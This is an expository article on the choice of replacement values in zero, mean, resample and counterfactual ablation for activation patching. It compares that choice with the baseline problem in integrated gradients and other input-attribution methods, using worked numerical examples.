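# Zero, mean and resample ablation: the baseline problem of feature attribution inside activation patching

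## What does it mean to remove part of a neural network?

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. They run the network on an input, overwrite the numbers that one part produces, let the rest of the computation continue, and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. The method is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. If the output gets much worse, researchers usually conclude that the part mattered. But the original numbers have to be replaced with others, and the result depends on which ones the researcher picks.

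### Transformers and the IOI task

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that much later work adopts. In their picture each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the embedding and to which every layer adds its output:

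final residual stream = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities.

A standard layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the residual streams at those positions, multiplies the sum by a matrix, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The second part is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function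 to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can intervene on. A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a given input. Studying neurons involves far more components than studying heads and MLP layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 heads and MLP layers combined in their smallest model and 1,188 in their largest, but at least 229,376 neurons in every model.

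The running example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The natural next word is "John", and researchers call the task of predicting it indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They traced the behaviour to a circuit (a small set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour) of 26 heads. They report that some heads detect that one name occurs twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. Three "Name Mover Heads" then attend from the last token mostly to the remaining name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and write a vector that raises that name's logit. One of the three is head 9.9, which is head 9 in layer 9, counting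 from zero.

### Scoring the output

To say that an ablation made the output worse, a researcher needs a number. The one used in training is the next-token loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and a token with probability 0.49 costs about 0.71. (On IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%.)

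The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions, here the intact model's distribution P and the altered model's distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

This measure is zero only if the two output distributions assign the same probability to every token. It doesn't require a correct answer, so it is useful for general text, but it also includes changes unrelated to the task.

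The logit difference is a narrower measure. On the example prompt, it is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". A component that raises both logits equally does not change it, so it measures the choice between the names separately from the expectation that some name will follow. Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

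Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. Since the residual stream is a sum, a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas the same addition to a logit may change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They also warn that the difference can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell, so checking both logits is worthwhile.

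### Why something must take the component's place

Suppose a researcher wants to remove head 9.9. Layers 10 and 11 still multiply the residual stream by fixed matrices, which only accept a vector of the usual length. The closest the researcher can get to deleting the head is to leave its output out of the sum that forms the residual stream. This is the same as replacing the output with a vector of zeros, which is one possible value among many.

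Wang and colleagues call zero "an arbitrary value" because later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, present throughout training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activation into its average over some set of inputs and a deviation specific to the current input. Replacing the activation with zero removes both terms, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. If later components do use the average, the two replacements measure different effects.

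Barez and colleagues give the general measure that covers all such experiments. In slightly simplified notation:

effect = M( f(x) ) − M( f(x with a ← r) )

Here f is the model, x the input, M the metric, a the component's activation and r the replacement value. Everything upstream of the component stays unchanged and the model recomputes everything downstream, so the effect includes how later layers respond. If the metric is the logit difference, a positive effect means the component helped. With a loss the sign is reversed, and researchers often subtract in the opposite order.

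The formula does not specify r, so the researcher has to choose it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the operation in the language of causal models as a "hard intervention", which replaces the rule that normally sets a variable with a constant. The definition allows any constant in the variable's range.

### The common replacement values

Zero ablation sets r to the zero vector, so head 9.9 adds nothing on the example prompt. This removes the head's push towards "John", along with any part of its output that is the same on every prompt.

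Mean ablation sets r to the head's average activation over a set of inputs. If these are IOI prompts with many different names, the pushes towards particular names average out, leaving roughly a push towards names in general. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because it removes the information that varies across the set and preserves what is constant.

In resample ablation, r is the head's activation on another input, drawn at random. If that input is a prompt whose answer is "Alice", head 9.9 now promotes "Alice". Unlike zero or an average, r is a vector the head really does produce, but it carries information about the wrong sentence. A single draw can also be unrepresentative, so researchers usually average the results over draws.

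Counterfactual ablation replaces the random draw with a matched one. The researcher writes a second prompt that differs from the first only in the detail under study, and takes the head's activation from there. For example, changing the second "Mary" to "John" makes "Mary" the right answer, so head 9.9 promotes "Mary" instead of "John". If the head had added 1 to the logit difference, it now subtracts 1, so the measured effect is 2, compared with 1 under zero ablation (before later layers respond). *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports this kind of reversal across all heads. Replacing every head's activations with those from corrupted prompts changed GPT-2 small's mean logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. The difference would have been near zero if the heads had only lost their preference between the two names.

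Another option is to use three unrelated names in the sentence, so that no name repeats. This tests for whatever detects the repetition as well as for the name itself. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such corruptions, each testing a different property, and advise researchers to keep track of what their second prompt leaves unchanged. For example, a head that responds only to the text being in English will show no effect under any of these corruptions.

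Gaussian noise comes in more than one form. The simplest adds random numbers to the activation, r = a + noise, which obscures the direction for "John" if the noise is large enough. A common variant adds noise to the input embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes adding noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings to the embeddings of the key tokens. On IOI prompts, the key token is the second occurrence of the repeated name, so head 9.9 receives a corrupted signal about which name to avoid. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws the whole replacement from a Gaussian distribution with the head's own mean and standard deviation in each dimension.

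In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the source of the example prompt, Li and Janson (2024) sort these methods by whether r depends on the current input. They call zero, mean and resample ablation total ablations because r does not depend on it. Counterfactual ablation and added noise are partial ablations. They can preserve some information about the input, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and a noisy activation is the original activation plus noise.

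### The reference set

A description of mean or resample ablation is incomplete unless it specifies the reference set, meaning the inputs the researcher averages over or samples from.

For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over prompts with three unrelated names. All ordinary IOI prompts repeat one name, so an average over them would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, which is a large part of what the circuit computes. The same position can hold a subject in one of their 15 sentence templates and a conjunction in another, so they computed a separate mean for each template to keep grammatical information intact.

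*Conditional Co-Ablation* studies the same task in the same model, but takes its mean over 96 IOI prompts, pooled across all token positions. Both procedures are mean ablation, but they put different vectors into the network. The first preserves what is typical of a head at one position in one kind of sentence, while the second averages the head's output at the last token, where a Name Mover Head acts, with its output at every other token in the prompt. Li and Janson also cite research that averages over the training distribution, which would remove even the information that the text is about people and names.

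### Patching in two directions

Counterfactual ablation is one half of a broader technique, activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher starts with a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which either doesn't elicit it or elicits a different answer. They run the model on both prompts and save the activations, then run it a third time on one prompt with one activation copied from the other prompt's run.

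Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run. A large effect on the behaviour suggests that the component was necessary for it. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, this suggests that the component's activation was sufficient to restore it. Zero, mean and resample ablation resemble noising because they also damage a clean run.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose an output depends on A and B together. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, while noising A alone does no harm because B still works. Real networks contain cases close to the second kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only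 5%, because other heads compensated. A small effect under noising is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

Researchers often report denoising results on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean logit difference is 3.5 and the corrupted one is −3.5, a patch that fully restores the right answer scores 1. A patch that only destroys the model's ability to tell the two names apart brings the difference to 0 and scores 0.5, so damage can look like partial recovery.

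Papers use the term "resample ablation" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for noising, which replaces activations with those from a corrupted prompt. Li and Janson use it only when the replacement comes from an independently drawn random input, and they call replacement from a matched corrupted prompt "counterfactual ablation". Their usage is clearer because it gives separate names to two procedures that put different information into the network.

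### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find better ones. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, the latents, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per latent. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the latents, which keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one recognisable concept. They can ablate a latent like any other component, or test the whole SAE by splicing it in, which means running the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. The reconstruction is never exact, so the model continues from a slightly different vector.

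Splicing also fits the general formula, with the reconstruction as r. In each of these experiments, the formula gives a single number that combines the effect of losing the component's information with the effects of the replacement, such as a missing offset, another sentence's name, noise or a reconstruction error, so the number alone doesn't show how much comes from each. Researchers who explain predictions by scoring pixels or words had already met a similar difficulty with methods such as integrated gradients, which compare the input with a chosen "baseline" input.

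## What went wrong with baselines in input attribution?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels matter more. For a medical model, the features might be a patient's age, weight and blood sugar.

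Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that attribution scores need something to compare the input with. When people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a situation in which the cause was absent. For a network, the comparison is with a baseline, an input that stands for "no features". Sundararajan et al. thought the black image was a natural baseline for object recognition, because it shows no object and the network gives the class in question a score close to zero.

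### Integrated gradients

An obvious way to score a feature is to take the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly. But gradients can be close to zero for features that the network relies on heavily. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Image classifiers behave similarly, since a small change to the pixels of a clear photograph rarely changes the label the network assigns.

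Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂x_i ] dα

Here i is the feature and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output.

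This agreement is an instance of a general property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a short proof of completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Let g(α) be the network's output at point α on the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features i of ∂f/∂x_i times (x_i − x′_i). Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the sum gives the total of the attributions, so the two are equal. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with 20 to 300 points on the line and use completeness to check whether they took enough.

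Completeness holds for every baseline, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. Take the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the input (0, 1), where the output is 2. With the baseline (0, 0), whose output is 0, the attributions are 0 and 2, so only the second feature matters. With the baseline (1, 1), whose output is 5, they are −3 and 0, so only the first matters. Both sets of attributions sum to the input's output minus the baseline's output, as completeness requires.

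### Features that equal the baseline

The zeros in that example come from the factor (x_i − x′_i). If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, its attribution is zero, even if the output depends strongly on it.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates the problem using a model that predicts a patient's health risk and has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose it predicts a high risk for a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is the all-zeros vector, a common default, blood sugar gets an importance of exactly 0.

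The same thing happens with images. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns no importance to black pixels, even when they make up the object. In one of their examples, the saliency map for a photograph of a killer whale does not highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

Sturmfels and colleagues note that this behaviour is part of what a baseline is for, because an attribution method shouldn't highlight missing features. But most models have no special value for "missing". Black is used to represent missing pixel information, even though it is also the colour of many objects.

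Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions roughly add up to the output itself. They add that this is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline for an elephant photograph, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. They therefore also ask for "a complete absence of signal", but concede that an image of random noise meets this condition as well as a black image does. They prefer black partly because it can produce cleaner pictures of edges. For text they use the all-zero embedding vector, which corresponds to no actual word. Their justification is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

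### Alternatives to a single colour

Sturmfels and colleagues considered several other baselines for images. One of them, the maximum distance baseline, sets each pixel to whichever end of the allowed range is farther from its current value. No pixel then equals its baseline, but the resulting image is roughly a high-contrast negative of the photograph, so it contains a lot of information about the original and represents absence poorly.

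A blurred copy of the image looks more like missing information to a person, but using it as the baseline biases the saliency map towards high-frequency detail. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so the factor (x_i − x′_i) is small for pixels that resemble their neighbours and large at edges and in fine texture.

Random noise avoids this bias. The researcher can draw every pixel uniformly from the allowed range, or add Gaussian noise to the original image. But with a single draw, some baseline pixels will be close to the corresponding input pixels, so the map will have blind spots in random places.

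Averaging the attributions over many baselines removes these accidental blind spots. In the version called expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues, the baselines come from a distribution D:

EG_i(x) = average over x′ from D and α from [0, 1] of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂x_i

A natural choice for D is the training data, so that each baseline is a real photograph. Completeness still holds, with the average output over the baselines in place of f(x′). Expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients because it has to sample both the baselines and the points on each line. With 500 samples, integrated gradients had visibly converged in their plots, while expected gradients was further from convergence.

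The researcher also has to choose D, and a choice such as independent noise at every pixel ignores the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels in real images. Averaging over baselines also doesn't always prevent attributions of zero. If the model is linear with weights w_i, expected gradients reduces to w_i times the difference between x_i and the feature's average under D, so a feature at its average value still gets no importance. For blood sugar this is more sensible than a baseline of 0, because an average reading is unremarkable, but the researcher is still deciding what counts as absence.

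### Testing baselines by deleting pixels

Choosing the baseline whose saliency maps look best is unreliable. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the right answer. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy by relying heavily on the corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while an edge detector that ignores the network produced a neat outline of the digit, which looks like a better explanation but is wrong.

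They therefore also ran deletion tests, which they call ablation tests. The researcher ranks pixels by importance, replaces the top-ranked ones, and measures how far the network's score for the right class falls. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly. They used the Inception V4 network and 1,000 correctly classified images, ranked the pixels with each baseline, and replaced them with either a mean value or blurred values. A random ranking served as a control.

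Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines in these tests. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the pixels. A second version of the tests replaced a whole box around the centre of the highlighted region. In that version, all baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random. One suggested explanation is that objects usually sit in the middle of the picture, where a random map is also centred.

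For a linear model, it is easy to see why the blur baseline does well when the deletion test also blurs. Replacing feature i with a value r_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − r_i), which is the integrated-gradients attribution with r as the baseline. Attributions computed with r will therefore get the best possible score on a deletion test that uses r. Deep networks aren't linear, but the blur baseline's advantage fits this pattern. Sturmfels and colleagues asked whether the uniform baseline would also do better on a test with uniform noise, and left the experiment to others.

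In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) separately vary the baseline used to compute the attributions and the replacement used to test them, because matching the two confounds the comparison.

### Distribution shift and retraining

Even with the two choices separated, a deletion test has another weakness, because a photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that scores might drop just because the network had never seen such images. This was one reason they justified their method with axioms instead of experiments.

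In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the images, and most of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with them.

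Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), builds on this comparison. The researcher uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top fraction with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. The new network can learn that the mean colour carries no information. If accuracy still falls sharply, the ranking must have found informative pixels.

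Hooker and colleagues first checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed the uninformative 75% of the features.

They then applied ROAR to three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. Integrated gradients, plain gradients and the related method guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every fraction removed, from 10% to 90%. Two methods that combine squared or varying gradients over noisy copies of the image did much better than random. They used only a black baseline for integrated gradients, so the experiment can't show how much of the method's failure was due to that choice.

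Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the researcher tests a different network from the one the attributions explain. This matters most when features are correlated. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a dataset with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. An accurate attribution method assigns all the importance to that feature. Under ROAR, the researcher deletes it and retrains the model, which learns to use the second feature, so accuracy barely changes. The attribution method then looks bad even though it was right about the original model.

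Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone. They therefore remove features in stages and look for a sudden drop, which can reveal that a redundant set exists but not which member the original network used. Pixels are a hard case because each one is strongly correlated with its neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR scores are persistently biased towards blurry attribution maps.

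One defense of the simpler deletion tests is that integrated gradients also runs the network on mixtures of the input and the baseline, which are not natural images either. Anyone who rejects deletion tests because they use unfamiliar inputs has the same reason to doubt the attributions from integrated gradients.

### Tabular data

Results on tabular data are no more settled than those on images. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested four attribution methods on five datasets, including ones on credit card fraud, spam and criminal reoffending. They replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how much classification performance fell.

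No baseline was consistently best. Constant values, blurred values, Gaussian noise around the input and samples from the training data were all competitive on average. Uniform noise and maximum distance often performed little or no better than a random ranking, although uniform noise had done well on images. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data, and that uniform noise poorly approximates a table with very different kinds of columns.

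Hameed and colleagues criticise this study for using only one kind of replacement in its tests, drawing just 10 samples for the baselines that need sampling, and borrowing baselines from image processing that make little sense for tabular data. They also propose a check that addresses distribution shift without retraining on ablated data. They train a model on shuffled labels, so it learns nothing useful, and treat its performance as a floor. If the real model falls below that floor during a deletion test, something other than lost information is probably responsible.

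Simulations in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) suggest that the baseline is the main reason attribution methods disagree on tabular data. The simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so the disagreement doesn't depend on the correlations and interactions found in real data.

### Rankings that change with the replacement

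The largest comparison of replacements on images is *Back to the Baseline* by Picard, Boissin and colleagues (dated June 2024, posted online in December 2025). They compare 11 replacements used in tests, which they also call baselines, including solid colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on the deletion test, using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could make a preferred method look good by choosing a suitable replacement. The same instability appeared in a vision transformer.

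They also prove that the problem exists for linear models. If the test sets features to zero, deleting feature i lowers the output by w_i·x_i. Methods that rank features by this product, such as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, then get the best possible score. If the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, the output changes on average by w_i/2, which doesn't depend on the input. They conclude that methods that rank features by weight alone, such as plain gradients, are best on this test. The proof has a sign error. Positive noise on a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the lowest score comes from the reverse order. Their main point still holds, because different rankings of the same features in the same model still score best on the two tests.

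A companion test, insertion, starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restores the original pixels in order of importance. A good pixel ranking makes the score rise quickly. On the ResNet50, insertion's rankings of attribution methods were much more stable, but for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score builds up while the images are still far from the training distribution, so the test mostly rewards methods that make the image look normal again in few steps. The deletion score, by contrast, builds up mainly on images still close to that distribution.

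Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, hoping the distortions will cancel out. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and the rankings still depended on which replacement they used.

That result is relevant to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, who use such a difference, called DiffID, as their main score. Their method keeps the baseline but changes the path, bringing in the broad structure of the image before the fine detail. They compared it with plain integrated gradients and with guided integrated gradients, which picks its path by changing the features with the smallest gradients first. They used a ResNet18, 500 ImageNet images and three baselines. Higher scores are better:

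| Method | Black image | Mean colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Kim and colleagues describe plain integrated gradients as highly sensitive to the baseline. Its score nearly doubles when a blurred image replaces the black one, which closes more than three quarters of the gap to their spectral method's score with black. The ranking changes too, since guided integrated gradients is the best of the three with the mean colour. The spectral method's score varies much less, possibly because a pixel that equals the baseline can take other values along the method's path, so its attribution need not be zero. Kim and colleagues still list the fixed baseline as a limitation of their method, and like most researchers they use a black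 image by default.

### The search for a neutral image

Picard and colleagues also set two conditions for a good replacement. It should remove information, and it should keep the image close to normal images. They measured the first by how far the network's logits fall as the replacement covers more of the image, and the second by comparing the network's internal representation of the altered image with the nearest representation of a normal image.

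None of the existing replacements met both conditions. The more effectively a replacement removed information, the further it moved images from the data. Many replacements also weren't neutral. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images containing only the replacement, it assigned most of them to a class with high confidence.

Filling the gap with a realistic image generator doesn't solve the problem either. One example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The deletion test correctly removes the snow first, but the generator fills the gap with snow again because the rest of the image shows a husky in a winter scene. The image stays realistic but still contains the evidence the test was meant to remove.

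They propose computing a neutral image for each network, one that brings every activation in the second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only the last layer's constant bias terms determine the output. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. They report that this image gives a better trade-off between the two conditions than any existing replacement.

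The improvement in removing information is partly built in, because the search directly minimises the activations that produce the logits. The resulting images also differ greatly between networks, and the search may not find the best one. A better trade-off doesn't establish which ranking of attribution methods is correct. The proposal also assumes that a vector of zeros inside the network means "no information", as zero ablation does for a component's activation.

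## How do the ablations correspond to input baselines?

Each common ablation has a counterpart among the baselines of input attribution. The similarity is partly historical, since Li and Janson trace many of today's ablations to earlier work on the importance of input features. Some researchers have also kept the word "baseline". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe replacement activations as samples from a "baseline distribution", and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) calls its replacement, which is always 0, a "baseline value". Every ablation involves an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, just as every baseline does according to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

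### Matching the pairs

Zero ablation corresponds to using a black image, in which all pixels are 0, as the baseline. A researcher who uses either one assumes that 0 represents absence. For text, the two methods nearly coincide, because the all-zero embedding that Sundararajan and colleagues use as a baseline is already a vector inside the network. A black image, however, generally produces nonzero activations, because layers usually add constant bias terms. Heimersheim and Nanda see no special meaning in an activation of zero, so they call mean ablation "slightly more principled".

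Mean ablation corresponds to the blurred or average image. Both assume that an average value carries no information worth explaining. The pixel-by-pixel average of many photographs is the closer match, because mean ablation also averages over inputs. Blurring averages over positions in one image, so even a photograph blurred without limit keeps its mean colour in every pixel. The average of many photographs is a featureless image that no camera would produce, and Kramár and colleagues likewise class zero and mean replacements as activations that are "never actually realized".

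Resample ablation corresponds to the sampled baselines of expected gradients. In both, absence means that the value is unknown, so the researcher replaces it with values sampled from the distribution and averages the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), for example, takes its replacements from 15 other prompts.

Counterfactual ablation corresponds to an informative baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to exclude baselines with content of their own, such as the doctored picture of a microscope. Counterfactual ablation includes such content deliberately and assumes that only one property has to be absent, while everything else may stay.

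Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, built baselines of this kind for integrated gradients inside image classifiers. They train a linear classifier to separate activations on examples of a concept, such as red objects, from other activations. This gives them a direction v for the concept. Their "concept-forgetting" baseline is

r = a − λv

where λ sets how much of the concept to subtract. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. They also tested uninformative baselines, such as the activations that a black image produces, and concluded that the best choice depends on the application. Their baseline differs from a matched prompt in one respect: it subtracts the concept, whereas a matched prompt usually puts another in its place, such as "Mary" for "John".

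Adding Gaussian noise to an activation corresponds to using a noisy version of the image as the baseline. In both cases the researcher assumes that enough random variation will hide the information. The amount of noise matters a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that a model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than usual. The allowed range of pixel values limits the noise in an image, but activations have no such range.

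Noise centred on the current value has another weakness. The added noise averages to zero, so if the output depends linearly on a component, the average effect is zero however much the component contributes. Expected gradients with a Gaussian baseline has the same property. The researcher has to look at the size of the individual changes in the output instead of their average.

### The same formula

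Let h(r) be the metric when r replaces the component's activation, so that the ablation effect is h(a) − h(r). If the change is small, a straight line approximates h well:

h(a) − h(r) ≈ (a − r) · ∇h(a)

Here ∇h(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. Researchers who report the change in the metric instead of the drop write (r − a) · ∇h(a).

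Nanda introduced this approximation in *Attribution Patching* because exact activation patching is slow. The exact version needs a separate run for every component, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. Attribution patching needs two forward passes, which supply a and r, and one backward pass, which supplies the gradients for all components at once. The replacement can also be zero or a mean. With zero, the formula becomes the activation times its gradient. For pixels, this product is an established attribution method called "gradient × input", which appears in the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

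Adding up the gradients along the line from r to a makes the formula exact:

h(a) − h(r) = (a − r) · ∫₀¹ ∇h( r + α(a − r) ) dα

This is integrated gradients, with the activation in place of the image and r in place of the baseline x′. By completeness, its total over the entries of a component's activation equals the effect of ablating that component with the same r. Attribution patching estimates the integral from the single point α = 1.

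In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use ten points on the line between two activations. They found the one-point estimate accurate for most SAE latents in a small language model, but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where the ten-point estimate was much more accurate. Li and Subramani describe a variant that uses the line between two inputs instead. All activations then change together, so a component's score may no longer equal the effect of ablating it alone.

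The factor (a − r) is the "difference from baseline" that gives black pixels no importance when the baseline is black. A component whose activation equals r gets a score of zero for the same reason. Exact ablation also gives zero, because overwriting an activation with the same numbers changes nothing, so the zero isn't an error in the approximation.

The same applies to part of an activation. Under mean ablation, r contains whatever is the same on all the reference inputs. If the current input shares it, it cancels in a − r, so mean ablation misses it. In Wang and colleagues' study, mean ablation misses a head's general push towards names for this reason. Marks and colleagues say that a model with every component mean-ablated still has information about the task but not about the specific input. Resampling from the same reference set has the same limit. So does using a matched prompt, where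 a head that responds only to the text being in English shows no effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's output depends on two components, each of which produces a single number:

output = max(0, 2a − 6) + b

On the input under study, a = 5 and b = 3, so the output is 4 + 3 = 7. On the two other inputs, which make up the reference set, a is 1 and 7 (mean 4) and b is −3 and 3 (mean 0). The table shows how far the output falls when each component is ablated separately.

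| Replacement | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Mean | 7 − 5 = 2 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Resample, first input | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Resample, second input | 7 − 11 = −4 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| Resample, average | 0 | 3 |

Zero ablation ranks a first, while mean and resample ablation rank b first.

Zero and mean ablation give different results for a because its mean is not zero. The current value of a, 5, is the mean, 4, plus a deviation of 1. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, which lowers the output by 2. Zero ablation also removes the mean, which lowers the output by another 2. Without the nonlinearity, this second drop would have been 8, but the first term cannot fall below zero. The two methods agree for b because its mean is 0.

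The difference between mean and resample ablation comes entirely from the nonlinearity. If the first term were simply 2a − 6, the two draws would have effects of 8 and −4, which average to 2, the same as under mean ablation. The floor at zero reduces the 8 to 4 and leaves the −4 unchanged, so the average is 0. The output is linear in b, so averaging the effects over draws of b gives the same result as mean ablation.

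Each draw changed the output by 4, so an average of 0 doesn't show that a is irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute values of their gradient estimates before averaging, to avoid such cancellation. Doing the same with the exact effects here gives 4 for a and 3 for b, so a ranks first again with the same replacement values.

### When the straight line is wrong

The example also shows how attribution patching can fail. At a = 5 the gradient is 2. For mean ablation the estimate is (5 − 4) × 2 = 2, which is exact. For zero ablation the estimate is 5 × 2 = 10, but the true effect is 4, because the estimate extends the slope of 2 below a = 3, where the output is flat. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between 0 and 5. The gradient is 0 up to a = 3 and 2 from there to 5, so the average is 0.8, which gives the correct effect of 5 × 0.8 = 4.

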